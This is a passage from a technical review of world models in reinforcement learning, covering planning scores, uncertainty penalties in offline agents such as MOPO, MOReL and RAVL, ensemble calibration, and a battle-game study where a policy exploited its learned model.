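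| Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 | After every step | 1,500 | 76% |

The rise from 30% to 47% is the fairest test of rollout length because the planner used almost the same amount of computation in both cases. It offset the longer rollouts by considering 17 candidate plans instead of 100. With longer rollouts and 100 candidates, success rose only slightly further, to 52%, for about six times the computation.

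Observing the real outcome after each step helped less than one might expect, raising success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts and from 36% to 52% with 30-step rollouts. A new image corrects the planner's estimate of the arm's position, but a planner with a five-step rollout still has to score its next moves against a distant goal.

Nearby subgoals helped most, but they and the pictures of the finished task came from an expert's solution to the same episode, with every object in the same place. A robot that had such a solution would often not need to plan. When the researchers used a finished-task picture from another episode, in which the objects could be in different places, success was 25% with five-step rollouts and 32% with 30-step rollouts. The longer rollouts improved results on seven tasks and worsened them on five.

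However, the subgoals were not enough on their own. In an earlier comparison on four tasks with the same kind of subgoals, a planner with an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, compared with 76% for trained predictors.

Other planners have succeeded more often on other tasks. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder together with the predictor and added objectives that preserve information about the robot's state and actions. Their planner pushed a T-shaped block into place in 98% of trials and completed a task with cubes in 87%. Alrasheed and colleagues studied only frozen encoders and leave open whether the same limits apply to models that learn their features for the task.

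### Choosing among another policy's proposals

A score that works only over short distances can still improve a policy that already proposes reasonable actions. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. At each control step, this policy proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted five steps of each, and the robot began the sequence whose predicted result was closest to a subgoal five steps ahead.

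This raised success from 65% to 77% across the sixteen tasks, and success did not fall on any of them. The task set is small, and resampling it gave a 95% interval for the gain of about 4 to 22 percentage points. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, scoring proposals with the learned model produced 82% of the gain from scoring the same proposals with the simulator. The subgoals again came from expert demonstrations, which the robot wouldn't normally have.

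On four variants of familiar tasks, selection raised success from 25% to 49%. On four tasks with new objects or movements, it raised success only from 2.5% to 6%. The planner selected a best proposal on those tasks too, but ranking first among eight poor proposals doesn't indicate that a plan will work.

### The difference between a planning score and a success forecast

Let $J(s,a)$ be a planner's score for plan $a$ in situation $s$, and add to it any amount $c(s)$ that depends only on the situation:

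$$J'(s,a) = J(s,a) + c(s)$$

The ranking of plans within each situation stays the same, so a planner of the V-JEPA type makes the same choices with $J'$ as with $J$. But forecasting success requires comparing situations, and changing $c(s)$ can reverse which of two situations looks more promising. Good choices are therefore no evidence that the scores can be compared across situations.

For example, suppose the goal is a picture of a cup on a shelf. In one episode the gripper is holding the cup half a metre below the shelf, and the best plan has a distance score of 0.4. In another, the cup is on the edge of the shelf and about to fall, and the best plan scores 0.1. The planner may choose the best available action both times, yet the episode with the worse score is more likely to succeed.

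The score can therefore rank plans well within one situation without distinguishing at all between tasks that will succeed and tasks that will fail. It isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be checked until someone maps it onto observed success rates. The same score might correspond to different success rates for cups and drawers. A score that covers five steps also leaves out most of a 33-step task.

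MuZero's values are closer to forecasts because they estimate the return through the end of the game. An evaluator can compare them with results, although the search needs only their relative sizes. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes planning by distance to a goal as promising but limited in performance so far. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest scoring progress towards the goal instead of closeness to it, for example by estimating how many steps remain. A step count would be easier to check against what happened.

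The plannable range did help predict success. For eight tasks outside the main set, Alrasheed and colleagues predicted at least 95% success if the range was above zero and at most 30% if it was zero, and they were right about seven. But the planner with subgoals averaged 99% on the four tasks that were variants of familiar ones and 10% on the four that were new. If those averages come from the same episodes, simply predicting success on the variants and failure on the new tasks would also have been right at least seven times. Measuring the range also requires successful expert demonstrations of the task, so a robot facing a new task can't work it out from its own imagined rollouts.

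## Offline agents that penalise their own uncertainty

An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out while it learns. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where recordings are plentiful and experiments can hurt people. But if the agent's forecast is too high, as happened with the Passive Dreamer agents, no new experience will correct it. Designers therefore often lower the forecast by penalising the agent wherever its world model may be wrong. For the penalty to work, the agent needs a good estimate of its model's errors.

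### Disagreement between models

The usual way to estimate these errors is to train several world models, known as an ensemble, on the same recordings. The models have the same design, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Where there are many recordings, they learn to make similar predictions. Where there are few, their predictions depend more on the starting weights and tend to differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the average prediction and the disagreement of $M$ models as

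$$\mu(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\rVert^2$$

Suppose five models predict that a ball will stop after 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 cm. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 2 cm². For a much heavier ball, they might predict 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 cm, a variance of 450 cm². The average is 50 cm both times, but the second prediction deserves much less trust. Disagreement between the models is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each model can also predict a spread of outcomes, which represents randomness in the environment.

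Models trained on the same data can also agree and be wrong. If $y$ is what really happens, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m-y\rVert^2 = u + \lVert \mu-y\rVert^2$$

If the ball in the first example really stops after 30 cm, the average squared error of the five models is 402, of which 2 comes from their disagreement and 400 from the error they share. The models can share an error because none of them receives the ball's weight as an input, or because every recording used a light ball and networks of the same design extend the pattern in the same way. Adding more models of the same kind won't reveal such an error.

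### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted the short imagined rollouts of MBPO to the offline setting. They replaced the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also proved that, under one condition, the penalised return is never higher than the real return.

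The proof uses the version of the return-gap formula that averages over imagined states. If the reward function is known, then

$$J(\pi,\hat M)-J(\pi,M_{\text{env}}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V(s')\Big]$$

where $V$ is the real value and the outer average runs over the states and actions of the policy's imagined rollouts. As in the simulation lemma, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bracket can't exceed the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, divided by $1-\gamma$. Now suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as this share for every state and action, and set $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The penalties then add up to at least the whole return gap, which gives

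$$J(\pi,\tilde M) \le J(\pi,M_{\text{env}})$$

where $\tilde M$ is the model with penalised rewards. If the agent also learns the reward function, $u$ has to cover errors in the reward as well.

The bound holds for every policy at once, so it also holds for whichever policy the optimiser selects. If no policy's score exceeds its real return, choosing the policy with the highest score can't produce an overestimate.

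The guarantee requires a large penalty, however. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. A model that puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states then incurs a penalty of 0.99 at every step, which cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune. For $u$ they use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for its own outcome. This penalises randomness as well as lack of knowledge, and it doesn't measure disagreement between the models. They acknowledge that this choice of $u$ has no theoretical guarantee, so the practical agent's penalised return may be higher than its real return.

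The penalty still helped in most of their tests. In one, the offline agent had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle, using recordings of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead. MOPO averaged 2,531 points, more than the best recorded run (2,312), while MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 14. MOPO also beat MBPO on 11 of 12 standard data sets. The exception was a Hopper data set with many expert recordings, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56 and imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

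### Halting in unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides situations into known and unknown. It trains four models and measures the largest difference between any two of their predictions. If that difference exceeds a threshold, the situation counts as unknown, and the imagined rollout moves to a state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward at every remaining step. The policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states, but HALT exists only in the model, so it doesn't stop a real robot that reaches one.

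MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy cross a short stretch of uncertain states if the reward beyond them is high enough, whereas MOReL ends the imagined run as soon as it enters an unknown state.

The return in MOReL's model is an approximate lower bound. If the model starts from the right distribution of states, the real return can fall below it by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

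where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and α is the largest share of probability on wrong next states in any known situation. With $R_{\max}=1$, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this comes to 198 on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. The practical version can't guarantee any value of α either, since it only checks whether the models agree.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies on recordings from a partly trained policy in simulated walking and running tasks, and plotted the return in the pessimistic model against the real return during training. The two moved closely together, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real one. When they used an ordinary learned model instead, real performance often got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.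 This is some of the best evidence that pessimism can keep an offline agent from forecasting too high a return, although it comes from a few simulated robots with a million recorded steps each.

### A choice that the penalty reverses

The planner in the last section had to choose between its current policy and two new ones. The table also gives each policy's uncertainty, summed along its imagined path.

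| Policy | Real return | Imagined return | Total uncertainty | Penalised return, λ = 1 | Penalised return, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 50 | 50 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 48 |
| New policy A | 40 | 60 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 35 |
| New policy B | 70 | 45 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 20 |

With λ = 10, the planner keeps the current policy rather than switching to A, forecasts a return of 48 and gets 50. All three penalised returns are now below the real ones. With λ = 1, the planner still picks A, and its forecast of 57.5 is far too high. The planner prefers the current policy to A once λ exceeds about 4.3.

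The penalty doesn't help the planner find policy B, the best of the three. The planner's estimate of B is too uncertain to rely on, and raising λ only lowers B's score.

Now suppose all the models make the same mistake about policy A, so its total uncertainty is only 0.2. With λ = 10, its penalised return is 58, and the planner picks it. Searching through thousands of policies makes the planner more likely to pick one like this, because the search favours policies whose errors the ensemble has missed.

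### Recalibrating the model on held-out data

If a model's uncertainty estimates are too high or too low, developers can correct them using data that the model didn't train on. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) split the agent's experience in two. They trained a probabilistic model on one part and compared its forecasts with what happened in the other. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that a robot's speed will stay below some value, but the speed stays below such values only 80% of the time. A small extra function, the recalibrator, learns to change the 90% to 80% and to correct other probabilities in the same way. The agent then plans with the corrected forecasts.

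In one experiment, a planner ordered perishable goods for a shop, using sales records for 100 items from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. It was scored on the total units of wasted stock and unmet demand. Over three months of later sales, recalibrating the model cut this total from 20,506 to 16,793, or about 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). Waste more than doubled, from 3,148 units to 7,466, but unmet demand fell from 17,358 to 9,327. The original model had apparently led the planner to order too little.

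On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On two other control tasks it did at least as well as the uncalibrated version. Unlike offline agents, these agents collected new data and refitted the recalibrator after every trial, so the correction kept up with the states the current policy was reaching.

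An offline agent can't do this, and a model that is calibrated on its recordings may be badly wrong in the situations a new policy reaches. Suppose that only 1% of the held-out recordings come from near the edge of a table, and the model always gives a robot a 95% chance of keeping the ball on the table. The true chance is 50% near the edge and about 95.5% elsewhere, which averages 95%, so the model counts as calibrated on those recordings. A new policy that spends half its time near the edge would keep the ball on the table only about 73% of the time, but the model would still forecast 95%.

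The error near the edge barely affects the overall average because the old policy rarely went there. Developers could check the edge separately if they knew it mattered and had enough recordings from there. They cannot do so if the recordings include no states near the edge.

### Offline agents that fail with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether errors in the world model were the only problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. They kept the rest of the training procedure the same, including the short rollouts from recorded states. Since a perfect model has no errors, the uncertainty penalties fell to zero.

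The table shows five of their nine data sets, with scores averaged over six runs. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. MOBILE was the leading method that penalises uncertainty, and RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues proposed. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" ones add recordings from a fully trained policy, and "mixed" ones include everything an agent did while learning.

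| Data set | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE scored below 20 on five of the nine data sets. Any other method whose penalty disappears when the model is perfect would get the same results, because it would then follow the same procedure. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure on most environments. That description fits the results on Hopper medium and Walker2d, but the largest drop on HalfCheetah was 22%.

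The cause lies in the critic. Suppose rollouts last five steps and a state is at least five steps from every recorded one. The agent can reach this state only at the end of a rollout, so it never tries an action there and the critic never trains on it. But the critic's value for the state still enters the training target for the state before it. If the largest possible return is 100 but the critic values this state at 200, a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 give the previous state a target of 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199. Nothing in training corrects the 200, and the error spreads backwards through earlier states. The policy then learns to head for the states with the most inflated values.

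Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. On Walker2d, the critic's values grew exponentially during training. Imagined rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to produce such values, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones, so the agent wasn't exploiting a faulty reward model.

A simpler experiment tested the explanation by training an agent to move a point around a plane. The rollouts used the exact rules of motion but lasted only 10 steps, while the task lasts 30. The agent's value estimates exploded, and its final policy ignored the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states only, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

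RAVL (reach-aware value learning) trains an ensemble of critics and builds each target from the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

If one critic values the edge state at 200 and another at 60, using the lower estimate makes the target for the previous state 60.4 instead of 199. Critics' estimates tend to differ most for states they haven't trained on, so taking the minimum lowers those values most. RAVL matched or came close to MOBILE on most data sets with the learned model, and it kept working with the true dynamics.

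These results suggest another reason why the earlier penalties worked. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recordings, where the uncertainty penalty is high, so the penalty keeps the policy away from them even where the model is accurate. Sims and colleagues found that the two kinds of penalty were positively correlated. They also note that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, and that on other tasks an agent may need protection against both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

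MOPO's lower bound doesn't rule out this failure. The bound applies to the full-length return in the penalised model, but the agent trains on short rollouts and relies on its critic to forecast the return after they end. Even if $u$ bounds the model's error everywhere, the critic's forecast can be far above both the imagined return and the real one.

### Whether disagreement tracks the model's real errors

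MOPO's condition requires the penalty to be large enough everywhere, which is a stronger requirement than ranking predictions by reliability. Early tests looked mainly at ranking. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty with the true error during imagined rollouts of Hopper, and the variance of the ensemble's predictions tracked the error best. Researchers still often assume that uncertainty and error are closely related. For example, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes errors outside the data as typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty.

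*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested separately whether disagreement between models ranks prediction errors correctly and whether it matches their size. The test used ten 20-second recordings and a published world model of a four-legged robot, in which disagreement between five models serves as a penalty. Over rollouts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement were the right size.

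Singh would have had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368 to match the errors. MOPO's condition concerns one-step errors, so a larger λ might make up for the factor of 6.6. But no single multiplier can turn the disagreement into a margin of error for both short and long forecasts.

The ensemble's design causes part of the problem. Its five models share 89% of their parameters. At each step, the program also feeds their average prediction back to all of them, so their predicted futures never separate. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Training the models as fully separate networks also helped, but their disagreement was still too small.

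Singh then fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length. Fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, the multipliers brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to its target. But at 100 steps only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a normal distribution, so large errors were still more common than the forecasts implied. The published model may also have been trained on these recordings. For models that Singh trained and tested on separate recordings, one-standard-deviation coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%, but it was close to the target in only 72 of 180 checks across all forecast lengths. The study covers one robot with one way of walking, and Singh didn't train a policy to measure how the errors would affect its performance.

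Disagreement can also fail to rank predictions by their error. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five versions of a visual world model called PreJEPA on a simulated running task. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations produced by a policy for the task, which were close to the training data. In situations produced by random behaviour, which were further from that data, it was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. An offline agent most needs a warning in these less familiar situations.

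Other models did better, with correlations of 0.776 for one family of world models and 0.417 for another across familiar and less familiar situations. Vakalis also tried adding a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA, but the same formula slightly worsened it for the other two families.

*Biased Dreams* (2026) found that in long rollouts of Dreamer-type world models, disagreement between next-step predictions can stop reflecting the error accumulated over the whole rollout, so the agent overestimates its reward. A rollout can drift from reality into states familiar to all the models, where their predictions agree, and the agent then applies only a small penalty to a future that wouldn't happen.

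Disagreement between models can be useful in training even if it is a poor measure of error. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that ended its rollouts where the models disagreed improved on its original policy, while an agent that didn't do this performed worse than its original policy. But it may be unclear why an ensemble raises few warnings. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a filter that rejects predictions when five models disagree more than they do on 99% of the recorded data, and this filter rejected fewer than 5% of actions. The paper suggests that the model may predict well somewhat beyond its data, or that five models may be too few to capture its uncertainty.

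## A ten-hero battle game where imagined scores missed the collapse

A policy can start failing in the real task while its scores in the learned model show no sign of it. Jordy Kieto reports such a case in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, an October 2026 preprint with released code. The policy trained only in a learned model of a battle game, and its win rate in real games on one side of the map fell more than once from about half to almost zero. After Kieto kept the policy close to versions that had done well in real games, it won 70.2% of its games on that side, but it never won on the other side.

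### The game and its learned copy

The game is part of PufferLib, a library of fast environments for reinforcement learning. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes it as a miniature version of DoTA, a battle game for two teams of five. The teams, called radiant and dire, fight over three lanes defended by towers. Each hero has three abilities, such as healing allies or stunning an enemy. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. If both ancients still stand after 6,000 time steps, or ticks, the game stops and Kieto counts it as not won.

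The policy controls all five heroes on its side and always plays against PufferNet, a policy that comes with the game. When PufferNet played itself, the radiant side won all 300 test games, so results for the two sides can't be pooled. But playing as radiant isn't enough to win, since an untrained policy won none of its 300 radiant games.

Kieto's world model predicts the next state of 206 units, including heroes, towers and computer-controlled creatures, from their current state and the actions of all ten heroes. It learned movement, damage, healing, deaths and tower falls from 2,000 recorded games, while hand-written rules add new creatures and set the heroes' levels. The policy then trained in imagined games of 1,400 ticks against an exact copy of PufferNet. Errors had much longer to build up than in Dreamer, whose imagined rollouts last 16 steps.

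Kieto used real games to retrain the world model and to decide which versions of the policy to keep, but never to train the policy directly.

### Real wins fell and imagined scores didn't follow

By the time the policy won a third of its real radiant games, Kieto had lengthened the imagined games, added a reward for winning and halved the reward for experience, the points that raise a hero's level. The policy then kept training while the world model learned from the policy's latest real games. In two runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real radiant games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine restarts in total. One run's learning rate was a sixth of the other's, but it didn't take more updates to collapse.

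During the collapse of the slower run, Kieto compared several measurements with real wins:

| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience | 0.29 |
| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Imagined towers taken | −0.10 |
| Policy entropy (how random its actions are) | −0.37 |
| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

Deaths in real games fell as the policy got worse, so a developer who took fewer deaths as a sign of better play would have drawn the wrong conclusion even from real results.

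The preprint doesn't state how many updates these correlations cover. If there were ten, a correlation of −0.37 would have a 95% interval from about −0.81 to 0.34, so policy entropy might still be a useful warning sign. The policy also played a random side in each imagined game. Unless Kieto separated the sides, about half of the imagined results came from games played as dire, while the real wins all came from games played as radiant.

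The results show that the imagined scores a developer would normally watch were poor guides to this collapse. Kieto's conclusion that exploitation is invisible from inside the learned game is broader than the evidence, because none of the measurements estimated the model's uncertainty, as disagreement between several models does.

*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) describes a similar failure in DreamerV3, caused by a change in the environment. When friction dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, a simulated walker's real reward fell from about 650 to 200. The imagined rollouts didn't reflect the change, although they started from observations made under the new friction.

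### Why avoiding fights looked profitable

The policy was learning to stop fighting. Its reward included a penalty for dying, and the world model overestimated how much experience heroes could collect safely. Suppose a fight is worth 1 point on average after the penalty for deaths, and farming creatures for the same time is worth 0.5. If the model predicts 1.5 points for farming, the policy will learn to farm. In the real game, the policy's heroes killed less and died less, and games ran to the time limit without a win.

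In Doom, the agent exploited its model by making fireballs vanish, which anyone who knew the game could recognise as impossible. In the battle game, avoiding fights is legal and even looks sensible, so someone watching the imagined games might not notice anything wrong.

The reward may also have been at fault, since a policy that loses points for dying and earns them for experience might fight too little even with a perfect model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse them in the real environment. So we can't tell from a reversal alone whether the model or the reward caused it. Kieto compared imagined reward with real wins, not with the same reward added up over real games, so the correlations don't separate the two causes or measure the return gap.

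When Kieto removed the penalty for dying, this delayed the collapse by about ten updates but did not prevent it, so the penalty was only part of the problem.

### A model that was wrong about the policy's own games

On games like those in its original training data, the world model predicted about the right number of tower falls, and 71% of its predicted falls were correct. Kieto then tested the models on 100 new games played by the final policy. None of the models had trained on these games. Each model started from real positions and ran on its own predictions. The counts of correct falls below are calculated from the preprint's figures.

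| World model | Predicted tower falls per 100 real ones | Correct predictions among them | Error in hero position after 200 ticks (map cells) | Error in tower health after 200 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 179 | 51 | 22.8 | 87.0 |
| After a first round of retraining | 127 | 51 | 13.6 | 64.0 |
| Continuously retrained | 116 | 60 | 9.7 | 42.7 |
| Assuming nothing changes | – | – | 28.5 | 48.8 |

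The original model predicted 128 tower falls that didn't happen for every 100 that did. Since the policy earned reward for taking towers, these errors made its attacks look more successful than they were. Retraining mostly removed false predictions, and the first round didn't help the model predict more of the real falls. Even the best model predicted tower health only slightly better than assuming no change would. The tests stop at 200 ticks, so they don't measure the model's accuracy over the rest of a 1,400-tick imagined game.

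The retraining worked like Dyna, with acting, model learning and imagined practice running at the same time. One program played the newest policy against PufferNet and recorded the games. A quarter of each training batch for the world model came from the 100 most recent recordings, and the policy received an updated model about every seven minutes.

Experiments on physical robots provide some independent support for this approach. In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video world model. When they kept retraining the model on the policy's own attempts, the robot tossed a ball into a bucket in 40.00% of trials, compared with 26.67% when they froze the model. For pulling blocks from a wooden tower, the rates were 69.33% and 64.67%. With 90 tossing trials per condition, the first difference is about two standard errors. The second could easily be chance,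 even with 150 trials per condition.

Luo and colleagues also found that retraining lowered their model's image error by a third on 64 episodes in which the policy played a tabletop curling game. But the retrained model had already trained on those episodes, so Kieto's test on new games is stronger evidence that retraining improves predictions.

Robot world models can also overestimate how well a policy will perform. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a model predicted that a robot would lift a cup and pour out its contents, but the same actions failed to pick up the cup in the simulator. Training on such failures can make a model less optimistic without making it better at recognising success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training on fresh failures reduced a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but lowered the values it gave to successful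 actions as well as failed ones.

### Keeping the policy close to a tested one

The two runs that collapsed already had a continuously retrained world model, so retraining alone didn't prevent the collapse. Kieto added a penalty for moving away from an anchor, the version of the policy that had done best in real games so far. The penalty is

$$0.3 \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{anchor}} \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{anchor}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{anchor}}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

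for each situation, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the new policy takes action $a$. Suppose the anchor attacks half the time in some situation and otherwise retreats. If the new policy attacks 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If it attacks only 5% of the time, the divergence is 0.83, about 40 times as large. The penalty therefore rises steeply when a policy gives up something the anchor often does, such as fighting.

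Dreamer 4 also penalises distance from an earlier policy, but it keeps that policy fixed, whereas Kieto can replace its anchor after a better result in real games. A new policy that matched the anchor over 60 real radiant games played 300 more on other seeds, the numbers that fix a game's random events. It became the anchor if it won at least nine more of those 300 games than the old anchor. Training restarted from the anchor if the policy won at most half as many games as the anchor in three evaluations in a row.

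In a comparison with one run per setting, the penalty prevented the collapse. Kieto then ran the full system with the penalty for leaving the anchor and without the death penalty. This run needed no restarts in 69 updates, and the anchor moved four times. The win rate as radiant rose from 53% to about 70%.

### What the better model added

To isolate the effect of retraining the model, Kieto froze the original model and a retrained one. Kieto then trained two policies in each model for 40 updates with the same method, starting from the policy that won 53% of its real radiant games. The policies from the original model won 49.0% of 600 real games and those from the retrained model won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

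That interval covers chance variation between games but not between training runs, and two runs per model are too few to measure variation between runs. The 58.2% is also only about one and a half standard errors above the starting policy's 53%, which came from 300 games. The evidence that the retrained model was the better one to practise in is therefore stronger than the evidence that practising in it improved the policy.

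The policies trained in the original model didn't improve, but they didn't collapse either, probably because the penalty kept them near their starting point. Such a penalty can limit the damage from a bad model, but the policy still needs an accurate model to learn anything useful from imagined games.

The full system gained another 12 points. It had a world model that kept improving, an anchor that could move, four times as many graphics processors and more updates, and the study doesn't show how much each one contributed.

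### Separate games for choosing and reporting

Real tests can also overstate performance if a developer uses them to choose a policy. Before the continuous retraining began, the policy that looked best had won 45% of the 60 games used for selection, but it won 34% on seeds that Kieto had never used for a decision.

Selection could easily produce a gap of this size. If a policy's true win rate is 34%, its score over 60 games has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Among 20 equally good policies, the highest score would average about 45%.

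Using more games reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. The final anchor won 74% of the 300 games that Kieto used to approve it and 70.2% of the 600 games reserved for reporting, with a 95% interval from 66.4% to 73.7%. The reserved games were split into two sets of 300, and the anchor won 213 in the first and 208 in the second. It was the best of 13 policies that Kieto tried on the first set, so that result could be slightly inflated, but its 69.3% win rate on the second set suggests that the effect was small.

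Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend the same separation for choosing an algorithm's settings. They found that the best-looking settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and that papers rarely report which seeds they used.

### The skills the policy learned

Kieto also compared how well the model predicted each part of the game with how the policy played. The table gives the retrained model's predictions on the policy's games, counting a predicted event as correct if it happened within four ticks of the prediction. The playing figures come from 20 real radiant games for each policy.

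| Event | Predicted number ÷ real number | Correct predictions | Kieto's policy | PufferNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | 33% | 9.95 towers per game | 6.2 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 47% | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 2% | Stun before 7% of kills | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | 3% | 0.13 allies reached per heal | 0.83 |

The model predicted nearly the right number of heals, but almost always at the wrong time, and it predicted few stuns. In the real game, the policy's heals usually reached nobody, and its heroes seldom stunned an enemy before killing it. The policy's heroes spread across the map and wore down towers, while PufferNet's heroes moved as a group. Kieto proposes that the model's accuracy on each skill limits the policy's competence at that skill.

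Kieto calls this an inference, because no experiment changed the model's accuracy for one skill to see whether the policy's play changed too. Some results don't fit the inference. The model predicted twice as many ability uses as occurred, yet the policy used abilities at about PufferNet's rate. The policy also played in much the same style before the continuous retraining began, when its model was less accurate. Rewards for damaging and destroying towers may explain part of that style.

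The death counts are weak evidence for Kieto's suggestion that heroes take too many risks because they survive too often in the learned game. PufferNet's heroes lost about as many lives in much shorter games, so they died about 2.5 times as often per tick as the policy's heroes. The policy's ratio of deaths to kills is high because it killed so few enemies. The tower counts are also uncertain, because the preprint's main results give about four towers per game for the policy and slightly more for PufferNet, an unexplained difference from the counts in the table.

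### The price in real games

Kieto used about 46,000 real games, roughly 38,000 of them to choose between versions of the policy. Overall, it used two real ticks for every five imagined ones, and Kieto doesn't claim that the method saves real experience. The games were cheap, and the cloud bill attributed to the project was $382. A robot that needed a minute per attempt would take about a month of non-stop running to make 46,000 attempts.

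The policy practised against a copy of its only test opponent, so it may do worse against others. Each version of the full training system ran only once. Kieto doesn't claim that the policy plays better than PufferNet, which won all its radiant games in less than half the time. As dire, the policy lost in about 1,290 ticks, not much longer than an untrained policy's 1,090.

Kieto suggests replacing most of the selection games with a few games per update and using the real kills and deaths in them to detect a collapse. No experiment has tested this. The correlations come from a run that penalised deaths, and without that penalty a policy could die often and still lose. Occasional full tests would still be needed to check whether kills and deaths continued to track wins.

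## Robots that forecast their chance of success before starting

Kieto's way of choosing between policies took tens of thousands of real games. Before sending out a robot, an operator needs a less laborious way to estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed. The robot can simulate the attempt many times in a world model and count the successes, or developers can train a network to output the probability directly.

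### Counting successes in simulated runs

Acharya and colleagues took the first approach with the Pusher arm. Their forecaster receives one real observation, the starting state, and predicts every later state. At each simulated step, the agent's planner picks an action by model predictive control, and the forecaster samples the next state from its predictions for that action. The planner then plans again from the sampled state, and this repeats until the task ends.

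The agent counts the successes in 100 such runs and reports its confidence in statements like "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". It can use the same runs to estimate other probabilities without retraining. In one example, it gave a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second.

Unlike the score of a single plan, this forecast covers the whole task and includes the planner's later corrections.

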